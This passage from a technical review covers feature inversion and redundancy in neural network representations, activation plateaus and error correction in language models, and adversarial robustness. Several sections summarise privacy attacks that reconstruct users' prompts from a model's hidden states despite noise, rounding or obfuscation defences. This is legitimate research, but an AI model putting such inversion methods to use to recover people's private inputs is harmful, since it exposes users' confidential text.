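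The same method can give very different results depending on its settings. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tried to recover 10-token passages from C4 using clean last-layer states of GPT-2 Small. At each position, they adjusted a continuous vector until the model's output matched the observed state, then looked for a real token near that vector. They recovered about 14% of the passages exactly with 250 adjustment steps and 84% with 2,000. When they also considered the nearest 10,000 tokens instead of the nearest 2,000, they recovered 97.5%, though they tested a different number of passages. They also compared their method with SIPIT on 100 passages, of which SIPIT recovered all and theirs recovered 96.

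Their failures were mainly on the most common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the vectors of frequent words lying closer together than those of rarer words, so that a slight inaccuracy in the search leads to a neighbouring token. This crowding would presumably also make common words more vulnerable to noise, but they did not test that.

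Onoo and colleagues search by adjusting a score for every token in the vocabulary and feeding the model a blend of token vectors. Two privacy studies report severe problems with this kind of search. Both consider models whose layers are split across several computers, where one computer might reconstruct a user's prompt from the states it receives. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, show that the gradient for a token's score is proportional to that token's current share of the blend. With tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all the shares are tiny, so the search hardly moves. An earlier method of this type recovered 0.4% of the tokens from Llama-65B, while theirs recovered 88.4%.

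Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, compared such searches on Llama-2-7B. Adjusting scores recovered no correct tokens from layer 2, an early layer. Adjusting the token vectors directly gave an F1 score of 88 at the same layer. (F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered, and 100 is perfect.) A third method of theirs scored 69 at layer 16 and 75 at layer 24. Later layers cannot contain more information about the text than earlier ones, so the lower score at layer 16 must also be due to the search.

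Qu and colleagues measured more directly where recovery fails. Their method narrows the vocabulary to at most 20 candidates per position, partly by using a smaller language model to predict likely next words, then runs each candidate through the model and keeps the one whose state matches best. The correct token was among the candidates 89.5% of the time, and when it was, the method picked it 99.2% of the time, so nearly all the errors came from the search for candidates.

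None of this proves that the search caused GPT-2's results. The same search worked on BERT and OPT-350m, which have similarly sized vocabularies. The AdamW optimiser also rescales small gradients, which should reduce the problem Qu and colleagues describe. Perfect recovery from clean states does not imply tolerance to noise either, since a small disturbance can make two states that differ by 0.001 indistinguishable.

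Where each model applies normalisation could also explain the differences between models, independently of the search and the amount of redundancy. BERT and OPT-350m normalise the output of each layer, which keeps its entries to a similar scale. GPT-2 and the other OPT models normalise only the input to each operation, so a few entries in a layer's output can become very large. Dong and colleagues saw values in the hundreds in the middle layer of Llama-3, which also normalises only these inputs. The noise calibration uses one variance for the whole feature vector, so a few huge entries would make the noise far too strong for all the others. Onoo and colleagues leave the cause of the differences open.

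Comparing each noisy GPT-2 state with the state every candidate token produces, and choosing the nearest, would settle much of this. Nikolaou and colleagues list recovery under noise as future work, and Słowikowski and Majewski used only clean states. Until someone runs that test, the sizes measured for GPT-2 are best treated as lower bounds.

### Noise and rounding in larger models

The privacy studies also tested recovery from perturbed states in newer and much larger models, because adding noise is an obvious way to protect a prompt. They report noise in absolute units, so their results do not translate into correlation distances. But unlike Onoo and colleagues, they measured how well the model still works with the same perturbation.

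Qu and colleagues split Llama-65B across four computers and tried to recover 150 airline reviews from the states that reached the fourth computer, after 60 layers. In one test, each computer added Gaussian noise to the states before passing them on. In another, it rounded them to 8 or 4 bits per entry. Perplexity measures how improbable the perturbed model's text is under another language model, Llama-7B, so lower is better.

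| Change to the states | Tokens recovered | Perplexity of the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 4.8 |
| Noise, σ = 1 | 79.5% | 14.2 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 78.9% | 10.2 |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 28.9% | 28.3 |

With noise of σ = 0.1, recovery was 87.7%, almost the same as without noise. At σ = 1, recovery fell by only a tenth, while perplexity tripled. Only rounding to 4 bits prevented most of the recovery, and it also left the output very poor. Some of this tolerance comes from the smaller language model that proposes likely words, so the figures do not measure redundancy in the states alone.

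Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B. They perturbed the model in several ways, trained a decoder to reconstruct messages about mental health from the middle layer, and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

- Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits slightly reduced the exam score and left recovery nearly unchanged.
- Gaussian noise on the token vectors at the input had little effect on either up to σ = 0.005. At 0.01 the exam score fell below 40%, with recovery almost unaffected. At 0.05 and above both collapsed.
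- Setting 70% or more of the middle layer's entries to zero brought the exam score close to guessing. The recovered texts still had a similarity of over 70 to the originals, on a scale where 100 is identical.

The last result is weaker evidence of token recovery than it seems, because the similarity score compares the overall meaning of two texts. In another of their tests, recovered texts with a similarity of 77 had a token F1 score of only 28. A similarity of 70 may therefore mean that the decoder recovered little more than the topic.

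The choice of decoding method also affected how much noise the states appeared to tolerate. When Dong and colleagues added noise directly to the middle layer, their search method recovered nothing meaningful even at the lowest noise level, whereas their trained decoder still recovered meaningful input. They name sensitivity to noise as a limitation of the search. An experimenter using only the search would have concluded that these states tolerate almost no noise.

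Nikolaou and colleagues also tested rounding. They recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. This test is easier than it appears if the candidate states came from the same rounded model, because rounding then changes the observed state and the correct candidate in the same way.

*DeepInvert* (Huang, Hong and Wei, 2026), the most recent of these studies, covers nine methods of disguising text and models of up to 27 billion parameters. One method, ObfusLM, secretly reorders the vocabulary and mixes the vectors of similar tokens. DeepInvert recovered 73.5% of the tokens from text disguised by ObfusLM, compared with 26% for an older trained decoder and 16% for the search by Dong and colleagues. DeepInvert also learns from the disguised vectors themselves, without being given the tokens they stand for.

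Huang and colleagues counter added noise by first projecting each vector onto the directions in which clean vectors vary most. Because the vectors have spare dimensions, this removes much of the noise but little of the signal. However, a trained decoder can fill gaps with plausible but incorrect details. In one medical example, the decoder reconstructed a pulse of 132 as 110.

Huang and colleagues found that, in text generation and in labelling individual words, perturbations weak enough to keep the model useful also allowed accurate recovery of the tokens. But in classifying whole sentences, some noise-based methods limited recovery while the classifier still worked. Whether a film review is positive is one bit of information, which can survive noise that destroys most of the individual words.

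### One vector for a whole text

All these experiments give the readout one state per token. Search engines often store a single embedding for a whole text, which makes exact recovery much harder. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, use a language model to propose continuations and keep those whose embeddings are closest to the target. A second model then combines several attempts into one text. On 32-token passages, they reached F1 scores between 50 and 60 with four encoders. In one example, the original email mentions St. Lucie County, printing, and excitement about a picture making money. The reconstruction contains all of these in a garbled order and adds congratulations.

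Recovering text from a single vector is difficult partly because a readout can't decode one token at a time, as it can when each token has its own state. It has to compare whole texts, and there are far too many of them. The last state of a decoder-only model is also a single vector. By the theorem it identifies the entire prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient way to recover the prompt from that state alone.

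A single vector also leaves much less room for noise. Applied to a vector of 768 entries, Shannon's formula gives these ceilings for arbitrary tokens from BERT's vocabulary:

| Tokens that one vector has to identify | Bits per entry | Highest correlation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 256 | 5.0 | 0.0005 |

Natural text contains fewer bits per token than random tokens do, so the true ceilings for the longer texts are higher. Zhang and colleagues report that their method still recovers the gist of a text with noise of up to σ = 0.01, a level at which an earlier method, vec2text, loses accuracy. For an embedding with 768 entries and a length of 1, that noise corresponds to a correlation distance of about 0.04. Nearly every token was recoverable from BERT's lower layers at a correlation distance of 0.7.

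## Whether the network itself treats the neighbourhood as one input

Feature inversion uses only the layers up to the one under study. Randomizing the weights of all the later layers would not change any readout region, so successfully recovering the input from a noisy vector provides no evidence of how the later layers would respond to that vector.

Two feature vectors decode to the same input if a readout returns the same image or text from both. They have the same downstream response if the remaining layers turn both into nearly the same output. Two vectors can meet either condition without meeting the other, as the toy encoder f(a, b) = (a, a, b, b) shows. If the next layer outputs h₁ − h₂, the result is 0 for every clean feature vector but 6 for (6, 0, 9, 1), which decodes to the same input as (3, 3, 5, 5). If the next layer outputs only whether h₁ + h₂ is positive, it gives the same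 output for (3, 3, 5, 5) and (4, 4, 6, 6), which decode to different inputs.

Researchers use activation patching to measure how later layers respond to a perturbed feature vector. They run the network on an input, replace the feature vector at one layer with the perturbed one, and run the remaining layers. They then compare the result with the original, using either the distance between the two states at a late layer or the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, which is zero when the two sets are identical. Onoo and colleagues decoded their perturbed vectors but do not report running the later layers on them. Most of the evidence on how later layers respond comes from other groups and from experiments on language models.

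### Plateaus around real states

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated the last token's state in an early layer of GPT-2 Small towards random directions, keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence barely rose until the angle reached about 40 degrees. A range of perturbations like this, over which the later layers barely respond, is called an activation plateau. They found no plateau when they started from artificial vectors drawn from a normal distribution.

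The entries of their states average zero, so the correlation distance is one minus the cosine of the angle. An angle of 40 degrees therefore corresponds to a distance of 0.23, and the distance of 0.7 at which text was still recoverable from BERT's lower layers corresponds to about 73 degrees. This suggests that text can be decoded from states well outside the plateau, but the two figures come from different models, and the search recovered text poorly from GPT-2.

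Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked at what lies between two plateaus. They took the last-token states A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer, and replaced A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value they measured how far the final state had moved from the original. If the later layers responded evenly, the graph would be a straight line. For prompts with different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in", the graph was flat at both ends with a sharp jump between. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.

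They repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models. In models with random weights the graph was nearly straight, and the jump sharpened during training. Plateaus are therefore learned, whereas an untrained linear encoder already has large readout regions if it has enough spare dimensions. The stable regions are much larger than the flat pieces that ReLU-like units divide feature space into. The output usually jumped once between two unrelated prompts, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer switched sign.

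A readout that returns the nearest clean feature would switch from A to B at α = 0.5, provided no third candidate is closer. In Qwen2-1.5B, the network's jump also came around the middle. So for unrelated prompts, the vectors between A and B that decode to the same input are roughly the ones the network treats as the same. Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

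### How later layers flatten the response

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the flattening through GPT-2 Large. Each layer made the flat stretches a little flatter and the jump a little steeper, so the result depended mainly on the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement. A vector's plateau width therefore depends on where the experimenter reads the output.

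Each transformer layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Fixing the outputs of the attention blocks changed the curves only slightly, but fixing the outputs of the feed-forward blocks removed the plateaus completely. A version of the model without normalisation layers gave almost the same curves as the original, so plateaus do not require normalisation.

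Cancellation between adjacent layers may also contribute to plateaus in some models, but plateaus can exist without it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) reports that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer has just added. The contributions of adjacent layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, and when the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack this pattern but still have plateaus.

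### Why a network might need to suppress noise

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a single property that a network represents, such as whether a text is in French. They often assume that each property has its own direction in feature space, and that a state is roughly the sum of the directions for the properties present. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more properties than the space has dimensions. A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the properties' directions must overlap.

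The small overlaps add up. Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product with a standard deviation of 1/√d. If s properties are present, each with strength 1, reading off any other property gives an error of about √(s/d). With d = 4,096 and s = 100, that is 0.16. Among 50,000 absent properties, about 34 would then register above 0.5, halfway to the value for a property that is present. If a layer computes with these values and passes the errors on, the next layer adds its own.

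A network that computes in superposition therefore needs a way to reduce small values to zero while keeping large ones. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) includes an error-correction step in its theoretical networks for this reason. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) notes that accumulating errors had limited an earlier design to a single layer, and that removing the errors allows any depth.

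A network can use superposition and still have spare dimensions. Only a few properties are present in any one input, so the states that real inputs produce can occupy a very small part of feature space.

The theory predicts plateaus and, more specifically, that later layers should respond more to a change along one property's direction than to an equally large change in a generic direction. This pattern is known as feature-specific error correction.

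### A test with mixed directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. In the standard set-up they replace the last token's state a in layer 2 with

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · ‖a‖ · u,

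where u is a unit vector perpendicular to a. This rotates the state by an angle α and keeps its length constant. They then measure how far the state in the second-to-last layer has moved, taking the median over 30 short prompts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this movement exceeds a threshold.

Nobody knows a language model's true feature directions, so the researchers used contrastive directions as candidates. A contrastive direction is the average difference between the model's states for matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The researchers built 33 of these, for concepts such as gender and wealth and for natural and programming languages. For each pair of directions, they measured the plateau-breaking angle along each one and along mixtures of the two in different proportions.

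If only the overall size of a perturbation matters, a mixture should break the plateau as early as its two components do. If the later layers respond to each direction separately, an equal mixture has to go further, because only 71% of its length lies along either one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim capture the difference in an exponent p, which they fit to

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

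Here α₁ and α₂ are the plateau-breaking angles for the two pure directions, φ sets the proportions of the mixture, and α is the mixture's own plateau-breaking angle. With p = 2 the equation describes an ellipse. A larger p gives a superellipse, which bulges outward towards a rectangle. When α₁ and α₂ are equal, solving for an equal mixture gives

sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) · sin α₁.

The factor in front of sin α₁ is 1 at p = 2 and approaches 1.41 as p grows. The last column of the table gives the formula's values for the median exponents measured in Gemma-2-9B.

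| Directions | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra perturbation an equal mixture needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| From a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| Optimised for a large response (MELBO) | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Differences of unrelated states | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
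| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The effect is small but consistent. An equal mixture of two contrastive directions has to go only about 5% further. The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all six models and when the researchers changed the layers, the threshold, the source of the prompts or the measure of response. Differences between unrelated states are the most demanding control, because the researchers built them the same way as the contrastive directions but from sentences with no shared concept.

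An exponent of 2 would not be enough for computing in superposition, because the response would depend on uᵀMu, where M is a d × d matrix. M has at most d non-zero eigenvalues, so the response could not favour more than d directions over all their mixtures. The linear encoder with spare dimensions also has an exponent of 2, because its squared decoding error is a sum of squares, so spare dimensions alone would not produce the contrastive result.

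Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions step by step towards random ones, and p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. They also ran the test on a toy network whose true features they knew. The network has 1,024 neurons and removes noise from inputs in which two of 4,096 or more possible features are active. Along the true features, p was between 3 and 3.4. Along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, it was between 2.3 and 2.6, much as in the language models. The real exponent could therefore be higher than 2.3 if contrastive directions only approximate the true features. But the toy network has random weights with only two adjustable numbers and an unusual activation function, and the researchers put little trust in its exact values.

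The results are stronger evidence that later layers favour certain directions than that superposition is the reason. A commenter on the report by Heimersheim and Mendel had objected that their findings could arise without superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus might reflect a general robustness, or the layers' tendency to return vectors to the feature manifold, without any correction of individual features. A direction with a high exponent p is also not necessarily a feature, since their preliminary search for such directions found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

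### Separate basins for different states

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, moved a state around a circle, keeping its length constant, and measured how fast the output of the following layers changed. When the circle passed through two states from natural text, a barrier of rapid change usually separated them. Artificial vectors with the same mean and covariance as the natural states each lay in an area of slow change, but pairs of them generally had no such barrier between them. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.98 in three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

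Finlayson and colleagues call the areas of slow change "basins". They also inserted artificial vectors into Llama and followed them through the later layers. At first the layers changed the vectors' lengths in an unusual way, often shrinking them, but after more layers the lengths grew at about the same rate as those of natural states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the layers gradually moving unnatural vectors into natural regions.

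The basins also correspond to differences in behaviour. Llama had two basins along the direction from the average English state to the average Chinese one, and it produced English tokens from states in one and Chinese tokens from states in the other. The researchers then pushed English states towards Chinese, choosing the strength for each state so that it landed at the bottom of the Chinese basin. On web text, 6.6% of the next tokens were still non-Chinese, compared with 8.2% for the best fixed strength. This modest improvement is evidence that the basins affect the output.

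Along this direction, one basin contains the states of many different English tokens, so it is far larger than the neighbourhood of one input. Finlayson and colleagues expect a more complicated geometry for very similar states, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts. There is less evidence outside language. Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Features Emerge as Discrete States* that features in a network that reconstructs three-dimensional objects approximate discrete states, with abrupt transitions between them.

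### Errors left by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates a state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In an experiment on GPT-2 Small in early 2024, replacing a state with this approximation changed the next-token probabilities much more than moving the state the same distance in a random direction. This was puzzling because autoencoders are trained to keep that distance small.

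In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) repeated the comparison on about 2 million tokens and confirmed the gap, but traced much of it to the choice of random directions. Uniform noise spreads equally over all directions, whereas real states vary much more in some than in others. When they used the difference between two artificial states with realistic covariance as the perturbation, its effect on the output came much closer to that of the autoencoder's error. The two effects were nearly equal at layer 6, but the match varied considerably between layers. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says the gap disappeared, which overstates these layer-by-layer results.

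The same work also corrected an earlier finding by Heimersheim and Mendel that moving a state towards another real state affected the output more than moving it towards an artificial one. Both movements partly subtracted the original state, and Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction probably explained much of the difference. The 2026 test with mixed directions avoids the problem, because rotating a state by a given angle reduces the original state by the same amount whichever direction it is rotated in.

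The comparison of noise types matters more for the study of redundancy than the autoencoders do. Onoo and colleagues found that uniform noise changed GPT-2's output much less than noise with realistic covariance did. Measuring a plateau with uniform noise can therefore lead us to overestimate how well the later layers tolerate errors that resemble real variation between states.

The size of an autoencoder's error is also a poor guide to its effect:

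- *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) cites a test in which inserting an autoencoder with 16 million dictionary entries into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.
- *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders at one layer of Gemma-3 1B. The share of variance they missed had almost no correlation with two measures of how badly their features predicted the model's behaviour.
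- *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports reconstructions that gave better predictions than the original states. Adding back the part of the error unrelated to the prediction raised the loss by 0.33.

In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) assembled artificial states from an autoencoder's directions, matching the strengths of the directions and the similarities between them to those in real states. The plateaus around these artificial states were still less pronounced than those around real ones.

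### Similar responses to different texts

Janiak and colleagues also compared prompts that differ only slightly, such as "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust". In Qwen2-0.5B, the output moved almost evenly from one to the other, without a jump, so they conclude that the two states probably share a stable region.

The straight line alone is weak evidence for this, because models with random weights, which have no stable regions, also give straight lines. The graphs also show each change only as a share of the total, which hides how large the total is. Janiak and colleagues cite a larger analysis of prompt pairs that supports the link between similar meaning and a shared region. In larger Qwen2 models, however, the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller, perhaps because better models distinguish even very similar texts.

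If "mist" and "dust" do share a region, the later layers can respond similarly to two states that an outside readout easily tells apart. The token-by-token recovery of whole prompts from GPT-2 shows that the exact token remains decodable from states like these. The later layers' responses are not identical, since the theorem on distinct states also covers the final layer, so whether two responses count as the same always depends on the tolerance chosen.

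### Experiments that come close to measuring both

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested whether models can answer questions about a sentence and also detect noise in their activations for it. They took eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters and added noise to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks in every layer while a model processed one of two sentences. They then asked the model either which sentence had been perturbed or an easy question about content, such as which sentence was about animals.

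Every model had a range of noise levels at which it answered at least 95% of the content questions correctly and also located the noise more often than chance. For Qwen3-32B, the range was from 0.10 to 0.22 standard deviation. In another test, the models saw a single sentence and had to say whether it had been perturbed. Without noise, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. With noise at the top of their ranges, most models answered yes at least 95.9% of the time.

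So a model can keep a sentence's content while its output still depends on the noise. Its answers to a question about animals may suggest that it treats the clean and noisy states as one input, but its answers about the perturbation show that it distinguishes them. However, the content questions were very easy, and the researchers did not try to recover the exact tokens.

By contrast, in Qu and colleagues' privacy experiment on Llama-65B, an outside decoder still recovered most of the prompt from noisy states that the model could no longer use properly. But these results are averages over many texts at a few noise levels.

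None of these experiments measures both how far a clean feature can move before decoding fails and how far the same feature can move before the network's output changes. Measuring both would take little extra work, because each noisy vector from an inversion experiment could also go through the remaining layers. In VGG19, for example, this would show whether the classifier still gives the same class when the noisy feature is at a correlation distance of 0.7 from the clean one, where inversion can still recover the image.

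## What the redundancy implies for robustness

Onoo and colleagues present representation size as a measure linked to a model's robustness. The word "robustness" covers at least three claims:

- **Tolerance of internal noise:** random changes to a feature vector do little harm.
- **Reliable classification:** the network gives ordinary, unaltered inputs the right label.
- **Resistance to adversarial inputs:** the network's answer stays right even after an attacker makes a small change to the input that is chosen to cause an error.

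The inversion experiments directly support only the claim that an outside readout tolerates internal noise. That tolerance is useful when something disturbs the features, as when researchers reconstruct the pictures people are looking at by predicting a network's features from brain scans. These predictions are noisy, and Onoo and colleagues suggest that large readout regions may explain why the reconstructions work. The network's own later layers may tolerate much less noise, as the narrow activation plateaus in GPT-2 suggest.

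Ordinary classification involves no such noise. The network computes only the clean feature vector, so the other vectors in the readout region have no effect on the label. Any link between representation size and accuracy must therefore be indirect. Both might depend, for instance, on how well the training images prepared the network for a particular kind of image.

### Correctly and incorrectly classified images

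Onoo and colleagues looked for such a link in VGG19, using 16 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. The network classified eight correctly, and for the other eight the true class was not among its top five predictions. The correctly classified images had consistently larger representation sizes, particularly in later layers.

Eight images per group is enough to detect only a large difference. In the main experiment, sizes at the start of VGG19's fourth group of layers had a standard deviation of 0.30. With that spread, the difference between two averages of eight images has a standard error of 0.15, so it would have to reach about 0.3 to stand out clearly from chance. Finding the same pattern at many layers adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same 16 images were used at every layer.

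The choice of images also exaggerates the contrast. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) reports that VGG19's top guess is wrong for 28.7% of the validation images, and that its top five guesses are all wrong for 9.9%. The comparison is therefore between the hardest tenth of the images and the 71% that the network gets right, and it leaves out the 19% in between.

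A more basic problem is that some pictures may be hard both to classify and to reconstruct. A small object in a cluttered scene is easy to mislabel, and its fine detail makes the pixel threshold harder to meet. Size would then differ between correctly classified and misclassified pictures even if redundancy had nothing to do with the errors. Comparing the same pictures in two networks, only one of which classifies them correctly, would remove this problem.

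Onoo and colleagues propose using representation size to diagnose whether a model's answer is reliable, though they call their use cases preliminary. The classifier's probability for its own answer is the obvious alternative and requires no extra computation, whereas the search takes about 20 minutes per image and layer. To justify that time, representation size would have to identify errors that the probability doesn't.

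### Why the noise images scored zero

Onoo and colleagues take the zero sizes of random-pixel images as a sign that VGG19 has not learned to handle them, but they tested only four such images. Recovery failed at every layer, even at the lowest noise level. This is surprising in the first layer, which computes 64 responses at each position from a patch of only 27 numbers. Random pixels have no structure that could lower the number of input dimensions, but the linear formula predicts a size of 0.59 even with all 150,528 dimensions. Uneven gains could reduce that figure considerably, but a complete failure in a layer that loses so little information probably comes from the search.

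The most likely cause of the zeros is the Deep Image Prior, which is slow to fit pure noise. The search succeeds only if it reproduces the random pixels with a correlation above 0.9 within 10,000 iterations. If the prior cannot do that, the size is zero regardless of what information VGG19 has kept. Onoo and colleagues ran their two controls on the prior with natural images, so the controls do not test whether it can fit noise. A simple check would be to fit the prior directly to one of the noise images, without VGG19 or added noise. If that fit also failed, we could not infer anything about the classifier from the zeros.

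### Random noise and the worst case

A representation that tolerates large random noise can still fail under a small, deliberately chosen change, because a random vector of length R in d dimensions has a component of only about R/√d in any direction fixed beforehand. VGG19's conv3_1 has 802,816 entries, so √d is about 900. The average size there, 0.73, corresponds to noise 3.6 times as long as the clean pattern, but the noise's component towards any given boundary is only about 0.4% of the pattern's length. Random noise may therefore almost never cause a failure for an image, even if a chosen change only 1% as long as the pattern would.

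Spare dimensions do not help in the worst case. In the linear encoder that preserves lengths, a feature change that matches a real change to the input produces the clean feature vector of another input. Inversion returns that other input, which is as far from the original input as the two feature vectors are from each other. With the usual threshold, recovery fails at a correlation distance of 0.1 for any layer width, while the tolerance for random noise rises to 0.80 with a hundred feature dimensions per input dimension.

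The same reasoning limits the readout region in real networks. Let x and x′ be two different photographs, and move the feature vector in a straight line from f(x) to f(x′). Past the halfway point, x′ matches the vector better than x does, so the search can no longer return x, though it might still return a near-copy of x. If the two clean features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the halfway point lies at a correlation distance of 0.29 from each. So the readout region of an image at conv3_1 should end by about 0.29 in the direction of an unrelated photograph, and sooner toward a similar one, even though it can extend to 0.73 under random noise.

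In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared random and worst-case changes to a classifier's input. Let r be the distance from an image to the nearest point where the label changes, and d the number of input dimensions. For a linear classifier, they proved that a change in a random direction has to be about √d · r long to alter the label. For a 224 × 224 colour image, that is nearly 400 times r. In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of random noise.

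The 2016 paper also covers an attacker who can choose any change within a random subspace of m dimensions. The change must then be about √(d/m) · r long. An attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the worst case, which may still be too small to notice. Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on 1,000 images per network. For VGG19, the measured lengths were within 4% of the prediction on average, for subspaces with between 1% and 25% of the dimensions.

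For nonlinear classifiers, the proof requires the boundary between two classes to be nearly flat close to the image. Two-dimensional slices through several networks' boundaries looked flat except where the regions of three or more classes meet. Where the boundary is nearly flat, the ratio of random-noise tolerance to worst-case distance is fixed, so an image that tolerates twice as much random noise is also twice as far from the nearest error. Representation size might therefore rank images by their worst-case distance, but this may not hold for feature inversion. Recovery usually fails because small errors add up in many directions, and uneven gains change how that total relates to the single worst direction.

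### Attacks that change the image

An attacker usually controls the image and not the features, so the spare dimensions usually provide no protection. Because the encoder computes the feature vector from the altered image, the vector has no component outside the encoder's range for inversion to remove. Inversion therefore returns the altered image.

Suppose the pixel values of a photograph have a standard deviation of 60, and an attacker changes each by at most 10. If the changes are unrelated to the picture, the correlation distance between the two images is at most about 0.014, far below the threshold of 0.1, so the experiment would count the attacked image as a successful recovery of the original. The feature vector of the attacked image can therefore lie inside the readout region of the original photograph even when the network mislabels the attacked image.

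Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, produced images that show almost exactly this. They took a source photograph and an unrelated guide photograph, then searched for a version of the source whose features at a chosen layer were as close as possible to the guide's, changing no pixel value by more than 10 out of 255. The result looked the same as the source. For 100 random pairs, they matched features at the second fully connected layer (FC7) of CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet. The network never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95 cases.

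Sabour and colleagues also inverted the features of the altered images. Reconstructions from lower layers looked more like the source, and reconstructions from higher layers looked like the guide. So an outside readout could recover a recognisable copy of the source from the early layers, even though later layers amplified the tiny difference and the network misclassified the image.

The attack is much less effective on early layers. The table shows the distance remaining between the altered image's features and the guide's, as a share of the original distance between source and guide.

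| Target layer | Entries | Pixel limit 5 | Pixel limit 10 | Pixel limit 25 | Limit 10, random orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 186,624 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Norm2 | 43,264 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| FC7 | 4,096 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

In VGG19, random noise is also least harmful in early layers, but the extra entries there probably don't explain both effects. The table shows that the attack gets equally close to the guide in Conv2 and Norm2, although Conv2 has more than four times as many entries. A likelier explanation is that, by an early layer, a small change to the image has passed through fewer layers that could amplify it. The attack on FC7 works just as well in a network with random weights (last column), which indicates that the effect does not depend on training.

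### Feature collisions

The altered images in that experiment show two opposite faults in the network. It reacts strongly to the difference between an altered image and its source, which people cannot see. It also produces nearly the same FC7 features for the altered image and the guide, a feature collision, although the two images look nothing alike.

In 2019, Li, Zhang and Malik, in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, showed how the ReLU function produces collisions. Consider a layer with two units that receives the numbers u and v:

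first unit: max(0, u + v)
second unit: max(0, u − v − 5)

The input (2, 2) gives the output (4, 0). The second unit is at zero because u − v − 5 is negative, and it stays there however negative that value becomes. Every input with u + v = 4 and u − v no greater than 5, such as (4, 0), (0, 4) or (−20, 24), therefore gives the same output.

In general, each active unit adds one equation that a colliding input must satisfy, while each inactive unit only has to remain at or below zero. If a layer receives d numbers and N of its units are active, with N less than d, the colliding inputs fill a region of at least d − N dimensions. The region has flat sides and may extend without limit. All later layers respond identically to every input in the region.

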